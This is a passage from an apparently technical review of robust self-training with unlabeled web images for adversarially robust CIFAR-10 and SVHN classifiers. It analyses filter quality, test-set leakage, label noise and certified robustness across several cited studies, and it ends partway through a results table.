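Comparing the two lists of words also shows a small flaw in the eleven-class filter. Fewer than 600,000 images in 80M-TI have a search word that occurs in CIFAR-10, while the WordNet lists of Uesato and colleagues cover about 2 million. At least 1.4 million images with search words for kinds of dog, bird and so on could therefore have been used as examples of "everything else". They make up only about 2% of that pool and probably cause the filter to reject some good images, which hardly matters in a collection this large.

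### Rare classes run out first

When Carmon and colleagues inspected a random sample of their 500,000 images, they found that many of the "frog" and "deer" images showed neither frogs nor deer.

Uesato and colleagues report counts that may explain why the trouble lies in these two classes. About 1 million of their 2 million candidates came from search words for dogs, and only about 50,000 from words for deer or frogs. (The paper doesn't make clear whether 50,000 is the number for each class or for both together.) Search words are unreliable, so many of those candidates probably show something else. Some frogs must also turn up under unrelated words, but a quota of 50,000 may well exceed the number of recognizable frogs in the whole collection. Once the real frogs run out, a filter that has to fill its quota takes the remaining images that look most like frogs.

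A very large collection makes this worse. Suppose the network confidently mistakes one irrelevant image in a thousand for a frog. Among 65.8 million candidates, that gives about 66,000 false frogs, more than enough to fill the quota without any real ones. Even a classifier that rarely makes such errors can produce a badly contaminated class, because ranking by confidence selects the images on which it makes them. Among 50,000 images from frog searches, the same error rate would let through about 50 false frogs. The true number would be higher, since irrelevant results from these searches tend to show things like toads and ponds, which are easier to mistake for frogs than trucks are.

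Search words protect against false frogs but limit the supply. If deer and frogs had 50,000 candidates each, equal quotas would use very different shares of the candidates in each class:

| Size of the set | Images per class | Share of "dog" candidates | Share of "deer" or "frog" candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 20% |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 100% |

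The true shares are higher because some candidates fail the 0.5 threshold. For the largest set, some classes had fewer than 50,000 images left, so Uesato and colleagues filled the gaps by repeating images at random. Each repeat gets a new crop and a new attack, but it adds no information about how other members of the class look. The set of 500,000 therefore contains fewer than 500,000 different images, and its rarest classes include every image that passed the threshold. The largest set is hard to compare with the smaller ones because it has both weaker images and repeats.

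The Gaussian model's stopping rule allows a new batch only if it is more than half as relevant as the images already chosen, which suggests a different quota for each class. With a million candidates, the dog class is probably still far from that limit at 50,000 images, while the frog class may have passed it. Unequal quotas would leave many more dogs than frogs in the extra data, which could bias the network toward predicting "dog", but giving each frog more weight in the loss would counter that. Neither group reports trying this.

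### How relevant the selected images are

Carmon and colleagues had the impression that 90 to 95% of their 500,000 images were relevant, but they did not measure the fraction. Labeling 400 randomly chosen images by hand would have given an estimate accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The average also doesn't show how relevance differs between classes. At 90 to 95% relevance, between 25,000 and 50,000 of the images are irrelevant. If all of these were in the "frog" and "deer" classes, a quarter to a half of the images in those classes would be irrelevant. By the 1/α² rule, which is only a guide, a class that is 90% relevant is as useful as a fully relevant class with about 19% fewer images, and a class that is half relevant is as useful as one with 75% fewer. Average robust accuracy would show little of such a loss, since frogs and deer make up only a fifth of the test images.

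Carmon and colleagues thought that more careful tuning would probably have produced better images. They decided against it, partly because some irrelevant images make the experiment more realistic. They also wanted a fair comparison with TRADES, so they did not use a stronger network for the filter than for the final classifier. They judged that 80M-TI holds few relevant images beyond the 500,000, especially if the classes are to stay balanced, so a better filter would not have found many more.

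### Filtering as a form of curation

Both filters were trained on 50,000 images that people had selected and labeled under written instructions, so the image sets they produced are better described as automatically curated than uncurated.

The labels used to train a filter are easy to overlook, as one of Carmon and colleagues' own experiments shows. To find out how many labels robust self-training needs, they kept the labels on only 2,000 to 32,000 of the CIFAR-10 images. With 8,000 labels, the network was about as robust as the best ones trained with all the labels and no extra images. But the filter that had chosen the 500,000 extra images was trained on all 50,000 labels. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a slightly worse filter should make little difference, because somewhat less relevant images worked nearly as well in another of their experiments. That is plausible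 for a filter trained on 32,000 labels but less so for one trained on 2,000, since Uesato and colleagues found that a classifier's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 7% with 20,000 labeled images to 48% with 500.

The filtered sets are good evidence that people need not be paid to choose the extra images, since the task already comes with labeled images and training a filter on them costs little. They are much weaker evidence that adversarial training can work with unfiltered search results, because the filter used by Carmon and colleagues discarded more than 99% of the candidates.

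The method also needs a suitable image collection for each new task. If the task's classes are as rare in that collection as CIFAR-10's are in 80 Million Tiny Images (80M-TI), the collection must be more than a hundred times larger than the set selected from it. CIFAR-10's classes are common animals and vehicles. Someone who wants to recognize particular machine parts or skin diseases would probably struggle to find enough usable images for any class.

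### Mistakes that the filter and the labeler share

After filtering, every image still needs a pseudo-label. Carmon and colleagues assigned these with a second network rather than reusing the filter's predictions. The second network had the same design but was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, without the eleventh class.

The second network was trained on the same frog photographs as the filter, so if the filter classifies a brown rock as a frog, the second network probably will too. Images wrongly selected as frogs therefore tend to get the same wrong label rather than a mixture of labels. In the Gaussian model, adding more images does not remove this kind of error.

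Shared mistakes are also hard to detect from inside the system. Checking the labeler's confidence would not help, because it is likely to be high for the mislabeled images too. A useful check has to come from outside, such as from the search word, a network trained on different data, or a person. A person would need to look at only a few hundred images per class to find out which classes have too few usable images.

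### Whether easy or hard images help more

Even when the filter makes no mistakes, ranking by confidence favors typical images, such as a frog in profile against a plain background rather than one half hidden by leaves. A network might learn little from more of these images in adversarial training, because attacks succeed where an image lies close to a decision boundary, and typical images tend to lie far from one.

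Recent research on curated, labeled images points the other way. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, measure how hard an image is by the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, averaged over an ordinary training run. Images with small gradients are easy. This is closely related to confidence, as the gradient shows when it is written out:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

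Here y_k is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident in the labeled class, every factor p_k − y_k is close to zero, so the gradient is usually small. If the labels are the network's own predictions, the images that a confidence filter ranks highest are mostly easy by this measure.

The EasyCore selection method keeps only the easiest images. The table compares it with random selection for networks trained on the selected images with TRADES. It gives robust accuracy (%) against a 20-step PGD attack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

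| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | ImageNet-100, easiest | ImageNet-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.4 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 36.3 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| 40% | 44.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| 60% | 48.0 | 46.3 | not given | not given |

Easy images do better in every comparison except the largest one on ImageNet-100. But the number of images matters more than which ones are chosen. On CIFAR-10, a random 60% gives higher robust accuracy than the easiest 40%. Ramesh and colleagues do not compare these results with training on all the images, so they show only that easy images are the better choice when the number is limited, not that hard images are harmful. Even then, easy images are not always the best choice. A rival method, which chose a new subset every 20 epochs to imitate the full dataset's training signal, beat EasyCore on CIFAR-10 when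 the subset was 5% or 20% of the images, but lost at 60%.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) call an image hard if the network often misclassifies the unaltered version during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy under A³, a strong automatic attack, from 51.8% with the full dataset to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. But clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7% without the hard images, and robust accuracy began to decline once more than about 20% of the images were removed. In a separate test that removed only the hardest tenth, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points under A³ but fell by 0.3 under plain PGD.

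Hard images seem to be a particular problem for adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on only the 10,000 hardest or only the 10,000 easiest images, clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 77.6% and 78.5%. With adversarial training, the hard images gave 8.7% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and the easy ones gave 39.6%. They argue that this happens because a network under attack can fit hard images only by memorizing them. In support, they observed that robust accuracy on test images began to drop when the network began to fit the hard images. They also offer a proof in a simple two-class model, but it is weaker support because the loss of robustness there depends on a fixed offset in the classifier and vanishes if the offset is zero.

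The results of both papers therefore favor the typical images that a confidence filter selects. These results may not apply to web images, though, because the selection there is much stricter. Removing images from the full curated dataset clearly helped only when at most a few tenths were removed, while Carmon and colleagues kept less than 1% of a web collection. Such a strict selection might return near-identical images, such as many pictures of a typical frog. Neither paper tests this. A fair test would compare web images of equal relevance but different confidence.

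Difficulty also doesn't show which images are wrongly labeled as frogs, because a rock that the network confidently classifies as a frog counts as an easy image. Lee and colleagues found that wrong labels on easy images can do harm. Giving random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images hardly changed robust accuracy, but when 5,000 easy images had random labels, robust accuracy kept falling during training.

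Lee and colleagues did try their approach with added unlabeled data, although they did not use it to select images. Because the right cutoff for removal is hard to find, they keep every image and soften its label according to its difficulty. If s is the difficulty of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, the network should give the labeled class a probability of

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,s$$

and divide the rest equally among the other classes. For CIFAR-10 they set λ to 0.5, so the easiest image keeps its full label and the hardest keeps half of it. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, this raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 54.1% to 55.2%. With robust self-training, the gain was smaller, from 57.3% to 57.8%. One might suspect that the filter had already removed most of the hard images and left less to correct. But the gain was equally small for adversarial weight perturbation, a stronger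 training method that used no extra images, so the higher starting point may be the whole explanation.

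## Near-duplicates of test images

CIFAR-10 was drawn from 80M-TI, so extra training images collected from 80M-TI may include test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, found an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image in 80M-TI, including all 10,000 test images. 80M-TI also contains near-duplicates of the test images, because search engines often return the same photograph in several crops, sizes and colors. A filter trained to find pictures like those in CIFAR-10 would probably rank most of these copies near the top.

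A leaked test image makes the test result less reliable even without its label, because the stability term doesn't use labels and the labeling classifier would nearly always label the image correctly. Carmon and colleagues note that Zhai and colleagues deliberately added the unlabeled test set to the training images in some experiments. That makes sense if those images are the ones to be classified, but the resulting accuracy doesn't indicate accuracy on new images.

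Leaked test images also distort robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. If the network of Mądry and colleagues memorized the whole test set, its robust accuracy could rise by about 54 percentage points, but its clean accuracy could rise by at most 13.

### Two rules for removing copies

Carmon and colleagues removed every image x′ that lay too close to some test image x in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

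$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072}(x_i-x'_i)^2}\;<\;\frac{2000}{255}$$

The threshold is equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 values by about 36 brightness levels out of 255. An attack that can change each value by at most 8/255 can move an image a distance of at most 443/255, so the threshold is about 4.5 times that distance. The researchers looked at images beyond the threshold and judged them substantially different from the test images. The rule removed 13.5 million of the 79.3 million images, or 17%.

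That is about 1,350 discarded images for each test image, far more than could plausibly be copies. Low contrast probably explains most of them. If two unrelated pictures have the same average color, and their pixel values vary around it with a standard deviation of s, they differ by about s√2 levels, which is under 36 whenever s is below 25. A gray ship in fog and a pale bird against an overcast sky can therefore count as near-duplicates. The loss hardly matters in a pool this large, though the extra data may have too few images of objects on plain backgrounds.

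The rule can also miss real copies. Brightening a whole photograph by 37 levels moves it past the threshold, as does mirroring a high-contrast photograph or shifting it by a few pixels. Barz and Denzler (2019) point out in *Do we train on test data?* that training often undoes these changes. Carmon and colleagues, for example, randomly shift and mirror each training image, which can turn a missed copy back into something very close to the test image.

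Uesato and colleagues compared images by their GIST descriptors, which came with the collection. A GIST descriptor is a list of numbers that records how strong the edges in each direction are in each part of an image. The researchers removed the roughly 1 million images within a distance of 0.28 of a test image, then checked a random sample by eye. Edges stay the same when a whole picture gets lighter, so this rule should catch brightened copies that the pixel rule misses. It should also keep most of the unrelated gray pictures. However, it may discard a different car photographed from the same angle, and it may keep a mirrored copy, because mirroring moves every edge to the other side of the image and reverses the diagonals.

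### How many copies slip through

The makers of CIFAR-10 also searched for near-duplicates by pixel distance before they released the dataset. Later audits of the overlap between its training and test images therefore give some idea of what such a search misses, although the makers may have used a stricter or looser threshold than Carmon and colleagues did.

Barz and Denzler trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image. One person went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. They counted a pair as duplicates if both images came from the same camera shot, or if the difference was visible only at a second glance. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together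 3.25% of the test images. None were exact copies. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the share was 10%.

Recht and colleagues found more near-duplicates in the training set, matching about 800 test images, or 8%. For each test image, they inspected the ten nearest training images by pixel distance and the ten nearest by a measure of structural similarity. They counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, color or position differed slightly.

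*Datamodels* (2022) instead searches by estimating how much each training image affects a network's prediction on a given test image, then shows the ten most influential ones to nine annotators. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the annotators said at least one of the ten came from the same scene. On satellite photographs, whose coordinates reveal the true overlap, this method found more leaks than a search by network features, the kind Barz and Denzler used. Their 3.25% is therefore probably too low even by their own definition.

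Frogs had the most duplicates in the audit by Barz and Denzler, with 59, and deer had 40, while cats had only 11. Barz and Denzler suggest that duplicates are more common where distinct images are harder to find. Frogs and deer are also the classes for which Uesato and colleagues had the fewest candidates, so removing test copies takes the most from classes that are already short of images. (Automobiles and airplanes had many duplicates too, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.)

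### The effect on clean accuracy

Networks classify these duplicates almost perfectly. One network that Barz and Denzler tested had an error of 5.3% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 0% on the test images with a duplicate in the training set. To measure how much the duplicates affect test error, they replaced them all with new images from 80M-TI, creating ciFAIR. Across six architectures, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 for CIFAR-100, but the ranking of the networks barely changed.

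The effect of the duplicates is smaller than even 0.41 points, because the replacement images are harder than ordinary test images. The network with 0% error on the duplicates made about 51 more mistakes on the new test set, all of which must be on the roughly 325 replacements. Its error on the replacements was therefore about 16%, three times its usual rate. If they had been as easy as ordinary test images, its error on the whole test set would have risen by less than 0.2 points.

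Recht and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. They built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of about 2,000 images, by repeating the procedure that had produced CIFAR-10, and took care to exclude near-duplicates. Thirty classifiers lost 4 to 15 points of accuracy on it. Near-duplicates in the original test set could explain at most one of those points, since they make up only 8% of it and the classifiers did well on the rest. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to small differences between the two test sets.

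### The effect on robust accuracy

None of these audits measured robust accuracy. The only direct evidence is a remark in the appendix of Uesato and colleagues' paper. For the first version of the paper, they removed only exact duplicates of test images, and robust accuracy was roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher in all experiments than after they also removed near-duplicates.

The published results of Uesato and colleagues already include this correction. With networks of the same depth, training with 200,000 web images improved on TRADES by 0.8 points under MultiTargeted, their strongest attack. The paper doesn't specify whether the near-duplicates made the same difference under that attack, but if they did, leaving them in would have raised the improvement to between 1.3 and 2.8 points. Their deepest network beat TRADES by 3.7 points, and an error of 2 points would be large even compared with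 that.

The size of the difference is plausible. Uesato and colleagues mention that networks trained with UAT++, the method behind these results, stayed below 80% robust accuracy on their training images. If a near-duplicate raises robust accuracy on its test image from about 60% to at most 80%, a difference of 0.5 to 2 points means at least 2.5% to 10% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the extra data. This is about the same range as in the audits of CIFAR-10.

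However, the GIST rule also removes new photographs that merely look a lot like test images. These are among the most useful images for training, so losing them may explain some of the difference. One could separate the two effects by keeping the near-duplicates in the training data and measuring robust accuracy only on test images that have none, but Uesato and colleagues do not report this measurement.

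The risk is smaller for Carmon and colleagues, relative to the size of their gain. Their extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points, so even a 2-point error would leave most of the improvement. Their network also had less opportunity to memorize the extra images, because it trained on each one only about ten times, compared with about 100 times for each labeled image. But a few remaining copies could still matter when two methods differ by half a point.

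Near-duplicates within CIFAR-10 itself are harder to avoid, because they help every network trained on the dataset, with or without extra images. If the network of Mądry and colleagues resists attacks on every test image that has a near-duplicate in the training set, its robust accuracy on the rest is 44.2% by Barz and Denzler's count of duplicates and 41.1% by Recht and colleagues' count, compared with the published 45.8%. These figures are worst cases, since a network may be robust around a training image and still fail on a slightly different version of it. Networks that memorize more gain more from duplicates, so duplicates may inflate the results of networks trained without extra images and make web images look slightly less useful than they are. Testing existing networks on ciFAIR would measure this effect without any new training.

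### Copies of training images

80M-TI also contains copies of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These copies do not leak test images, but they take up places that new images could have filled.

Neither 2019 paper mentions removing copies of the training images. Both filters had learned from those images and would be extremely confident about them, so they may well have selected most of the copies. At 5,000 per class, the copies could make up a tenth of a set of 500,000 images, a quarter of a set of 200,000 and half of a set of 100,000. If so, the reported gains came from fewer new images than the set sizes suggest, and each new image contributed more to them.

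Barz and Denzler did not look for duplicates within the training set, reasoning that at worst these give some images too much weight. In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) found much greater harm in adversarial training. Repeating randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% with no repeats to 27.4% with 30% duplication and 20.9% with 60%, and did not improve robust accuracy. In ordinary training, 30% duplication raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.1%.

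These results are weak evidence about web images. Even without repeats, the adversarially trained network was less than half as accurate as the one Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, though under a different type of perturbation limit. Repeating a random third of the images only doubles their weight, which should not lower accuracy by 14 points in a sound training setup. The better-supported concern is still that near-duplicates of training images waste places in the extra data. A trainer can avoid this by applying the removal rule to near-duplicates of training images as well.

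### Larger web collections

Web collections have since grown to hundreds of millions of images, and they contain benchmark images because the benchmarks are on the web too. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the test images of five benchmarks. They compared images by the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They counted two images as identical if their similarity was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. By this standard, LAION-400M contained between 1.8% and 10.7% of the test images, depending on the benchmark, and 4.6% of ImageNet's.

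The true shares may be considerably higher. Ramos and colleagues chose the thresholds to avoid false matches, and in a trial the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of copies that they had cropped, rotated, recolored or otherwise altered.

A network trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 67.7% of the leaked ImageNet images and 53.5% of the others. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because images that appear in many places on the web may be easier to classify. The leaked images raised overall accuracy by only 0.6 points because there were few of them.

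Leaked test images can also lower a model's score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in ImageNet's training set, nearly always under a different label. A standard network got only 30% of them right, because it had learned the other label. The same could happen in robust self-training when a leaked test image has a wrong pseudo-label.

Developers of large models have mostly measured such overlap after the fact. Ramos and colleagues list three examples, each with a different detector. The measured overlap was less than 1% between a collection of Instagram pictures and four benchmarks, between 1% and 5% for LAION-400M, and up to 21.5% for CLIP's training data. The developers often concluded that the effect on their results was minimal. Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training data or, where that is impossible, from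 the test set. They measured only accuracy without an attack, so it remains unknown how much leaks in collections of this size inflate robust accuracy.

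## Controlled experiments on irrelevant images, shifted images and wrong labels

Benchmark runs on web images mix shifted images, irrelevant images and wrong pseudo-labels, so they cannot show which of the three causes the harm. A few smaller experiments from 2019 to 2021 separate these problems better, because each changes mainly one property of the extra images. Their results suggest that wrong labels do surprisingly little harm when the images belong to the right classes, while images that belong to none of the classes are nearly useless.

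### Curated images as a yardstick

SVHN offers the cleanest test of what labels add, since its 531,000 extra images come with true labels that researchers can hide. Besides the adversarially trained networks, which faced attacks of up to 4/255, Carmon and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same sets of images:

| Training images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
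|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Core and extra images, pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core and extra images, true labels | 98.2% | 86.4% |

Pseudo-labels produced 96% of the gain from true labels in adversarial training (10.7 points out of 11.1), but less than a third of it in ordinary training (0.5 points out of 1.6). The 0.4-point difference in adversarial training is not much larger than the variation between the three runs of each network.

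The conditions were close to ideal. Every extra image showed a digit, and the labeling network classified 98.4% of them correctly because the extra images are easier than the test images. The small perturbation limit also helped. At a larger limit of 8/255, adversarial training on SVHN gave weak and inconsistent results, and attacks were still causing new errors after 1,000 steps.

Uesato and colleagues ran a harsher version, with only 1,000 SVHN labels and a perturbation limit of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Robust accuracy was 66.0% with the labeled images alone, 84.4% with 60,000 unlabeled images added, and 86.2% when those added images had true labels. They report that the unlabeled images gave 97.9% of the improvement that labeled ones did, but that figure seems to be the ratio of the two final accuracies. The share of the improvement over 66.0% is 91%. The same calculation gives 94% for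 their CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels, where they report 97.6%. Even with these lower shares, removing the labels reduces robustness only slightly when people have already selected the images.

### The same number of images from another source

Uesato and colleagues tested how the source of unlabeled images affects robust accuracy by changing the source while keeping the number of images fixed. Every network had the same 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. TRADES reached 32.4% robust accuracy with no extra images. Their own method reached 54.1% with 32,000 unlabeled images from the rest of CIFAR-10, and 48.6% with 32,000 from their filtered set of 200,000 80M-TI images.

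The filtered web images therefore gave roughly three quarters of the gain from curated ones. The 5.5-point shortfall is substantial, nearly as large as the 6.4 points lost when the number of labels was cut from 4,000 to 1,000 while keeping CIFAR-10's own images.

Changing the source may do more harm than measured. Copies of CIFAR-10 training images may well make up a good part of the filtered set, and in that case some of the 32,000 "web" images were really CIFAR-10 images.

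The attack was also weak, with 20 steps. If a stronger attack cut the 16-point gain from web images by 4.3 points, as MultiTargeted did in the full-scale comparison with TRADES, about 12 points would remain. The gap between the two sources should change less, because the same method produced both networks.

This comparison cannot show what was wrong with the web images. They probably included drawings, pictures that belonged to none of the classes, and images mislabeled by a network trained on only 4,000 examples.

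### Diluting the extra images with random ones

Carmon and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant images by drawing 500,000 random images from 80M-TI, few of which show any of the ten classes, and mixing them with their filtered set in different proportions. Each mixture contained 500,000 images. They ran robust self-training on each mixture, using a small network to save computation. Without extra images, this network reached 52.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

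The gain in robust accuracy grew steadily with the share of filtered images. It was still noticeable when half the images were random, and almost as large as with no random images when a fifth were. With only random images, the gain was negligible, but robust accuracy did not fall below that of the network without extra images. Carmon and colleagues published these gains only as a plot, so finer comparisons are unreliable. Also, only about 90 to 95% of the filtered images were relevant, so the mixture with 80% filtered images was about 72 to 76% relevant.

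The total number of images stayed fixed, so each random image replaced a filtered one. A smaller gain could mean that random images do harm, or only that fewer useful images remain. If random images have no effect, the 80% mixture is equivalent to 400,000 filtered images. Under the 1/α² rule from the Gaussian model, it is equivalent to 320,000. In a separate test with a larger network, 100,000 filtered images gave about half the gain of 500,000, so either amount should give nearly the full gain. The good result at 80% is therefore consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it.

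The two explanations differ much more for the 20% mixture, which is equivalent to 100,000 filtered images if the random images neither help nor hurt, but to only 20,000 under the 1/α² rule. The experiments lack a control in which the same small network is trained with only 100,000 filtered images.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment used a small network, so it could not show how random images affect a large one. Carmon and colleagues saw no overfitting in the small network even without extra images, but their large network overfitted badly. Random images might help a large network by making it harder to memorize the labeled images. They might also hurt it more, since it has enough capacity to learn thousands of meaningless labels.

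### Certified robustness is more fragile

Random images did clear harm in another kind of training, which aims at robustness that one can prove. The method is randomized smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, it adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so a large majority cannot flip. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning class, no change with a Euclidean length below

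$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the method classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius.

Carmon and colleagues set the noise level σ to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels, and estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. A guarantee for a radius of 0.435 requires about 96% of the copies to receive the same label. That radius covers every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, a quarter of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. To train the network, the team replaced the worst-case perturbation in the stability term with random noise, a method they call stability training.

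Relevant extra images help here too, though less than in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the 500,000 filtered images raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. On SVHN, the extra images raised it from 65.0% to 69.7% with pseudo-labels and to 70.0% with true labels.

When only 20% of the extra images came from the filtered set, or none did, certified accuracy was lower than without any extra images. The random images probably lowered accuracy themselves, rather than just leaving too few relevant ones. The 20% mixture still held 100,000 filtered images, and in the larger network that many filtered images on their own improved certified accuracy.

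Carmon and colleagues do not explain why stability training is more sensitive. One possible reason is that heavily noised images are hard to classify even without an attacker, so ordinary misclassification causes more of the errors, and meaningless labels should do the most harm there. Without extra images, the large smoothed classifier failed to certify about 41% of test images at 2/255, and 22 of those 41 points came from images it misclassified without any perturbation. For the small adversarially trained network, such images accounted for 19 of 48 points. The comparison is loose because a smaller perturbation limit always makes ordinary misclassification a larger share of the errors.

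### Wrong labels on images of the right classes

The random images in the dilution experiment showed irrelevant things and also had meaningless labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, Uesato and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 images and corrupted some of the pseudo-labels.

The wrong-label experiment set aside 20,000 training images to train labeling networks. From another 20,000, it kept the true labels of 4,000 and treated the remaining 16,000 as unlabeled. One version of the experiment replaced a share of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. The other produced correlated errors by training the labeling network on fewer images, from 20,000 down to 500, which raised its error from 7% to 48%. These errors are correlated because a weak classifier tends to confuse the same classes.

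Robust accuracy hardly changed as the rate of random label errors rose from 1% to 20%. With half of the labels wrong, it had fallen by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than that of the best network trained without the unlabeled images, so at least 44% of the original gain remained. Correlated errors did slightly more harm. Robust accuracy stayed nearly constant up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% the remaining gain was 6.3 points.

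In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of label error when the errors were correlated. An ordinary network trained on pseudo-labels mostly reproduces the labeling network's predictions, including its mistakes.

The loss shows why adversarial training is more forgiving. For an image x with the pseudo-label ŷ, the fixed-target loss splits into two parts:

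$$\max_{x'}\big[-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')\big]\;=\;-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\;+\;\max_{x'}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}$$

The first part rewards the network for predicting the pseudo-label on the unaltered image, so a wrong label trains it to make a mistake. The second part measures how far an attack can lower the probability of that label. The network can reduce this part by ignoring small changes to the image, whether or not the label is right. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" therefore still trains the network to ignore faint patterns laid over a cat. Since most robust error comes from instability, this benefit outweighs the harm from the wrong label.

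Random errors are also easier to tolerate because they are spread across many classes. When half of the cats have random wrong labels, 50% are still labeled "cat", while each of the nine other classes gets less than 6%. A network that cannot memorize every image therefore does best by predicting "cat". If a weak labeling network instead labels half of the cats as dogs, "cat" is no more common than "dog" among them.

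All the images in this experiment fit the task, and the 4,000 true labels were always available to correct the worst errors. The experiment again used the 20-step attack.

Carmon and colleagues found similar tolerance on a larger scale when they used fewer true labels. With 2,000 true labels and 548,000 other images, their large network came within two points of the best robust accuracy reached with all 50,000 labels and no extra data. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of the network that had labeled the other images, so it had corrected some of that network's mistakes. More true labels still helped, as robust accuracy was about nine points higher with all 50,000 labels and the same extra images.

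### Why out-of-class images help less

The results suggest that an irrelevant image, such as a teapot, is less useful than a mislabeled cat, even though stability needs no correct labels. In the experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Uesato and colleagues' label-free variant, which uses only a stability term on the 32,000 extra images, improved robust accuracy by 12.9 points. In Carmon and colleagues' small network, half a million random images with pseudo-labels improved it by almost nothing.

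The most likely explanation is that training on an image makes the network stable mainly around similar images. The network has to be stable around the test images, and its mistakes on cats happen where the boundary with another class, such as dogs, passes close to real cat images. A mislabeled cat image still trains the network in that region. A teapot image makes the network stable around teapots, which helps with cats only to the extent that both depend on the same simple features, such as edges and textures.

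A teapot also has no correct label that could win a majority, and defending an arbitrary label against attack uses up the network's capacity.

Batch normalization may add to the problem. Many networks use it to rescale their internal signals by the average and spread of the current batch of images, so unusual images shift these statistics for everything else in the batch. In their full-scale runs, Uesato and colleagues passed the labeled and web images through the network separately, which helped slightly. They also gave each web image an eighth of the weight of a labeled one because they suspected, but did not test in isolation, that distribution shift hurts and label noise hardly matters.

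However, the comparison between teapots and cats has a weakness, because Uesato and colleagues started from 4,000 labeled images and Carmon and colleagues from 50,000. When Carmon and colleagues applied a label-free stability loss to their 500,000 filtered images, the same small network improved only from 52.1% to 53.6%. So when labeled images are plentiful, even relevant unlabeled images help little without pseudo-labels, and stability alone cannot explain the full benefit of extra data. A better test would give random labels to both kinds of image, in the same network and in equal numbers.

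### Search results without a filter

Deng and colleagues collected extra images from a source unrelated to CIFAR-10 and did not filter them. They wrote 50 search phrases for each CIFAR-10 class, such as "Scottish Fold cat", "Northern Leopard Frog" and "Tanker ship", and downloaded about 1,000 Bing results for each phrase. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and called the set Cheap-10. The work took a few hours. The only human selection was the choice of the 500 phrases, which were much more specific than most of the search words used for 80M-TI.

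A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 68% of the Cheap-10 images to the class of their search phrase. If it did so by chance for a tenth of the irrelevant images, at least 64% of the set was relevant. The true share is probably higher, since the network must have misclassified some relevant images in an unfamiliar style.

The first version of the paper (2020) contrasts this with 97% agreement on the filtered 80M-TI images, which it takes as confirmation that those images come from the same distribution as CIFAR-10. That argument is circular. The filtered images have no human labels, so the 97% apparently measures agreement with the pseudo-labels of Carmon and colleagues, which came from a nearly identical network trained on the same data.

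In the final version, adding 470,000 Cheap-10 images to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 48.4% to 58.8% and clean accuracy from 86.1% to 87.8%. The ten-point gain is partly an effect of the baseline. Carmon and colleagues got similarly low figures without extra images (47.5% and 50.8%) when their network overfitted, so their result with early stopping is a fairer baseline. Both groups used the same network design and the same PGD attack at 8/255, and Deng and colleagues built on the other group's code, so their results can share a table:

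| Training images | Robust accuracy | Gain over early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, early stopping (Carmon and colleagues) | 54.1% | – |
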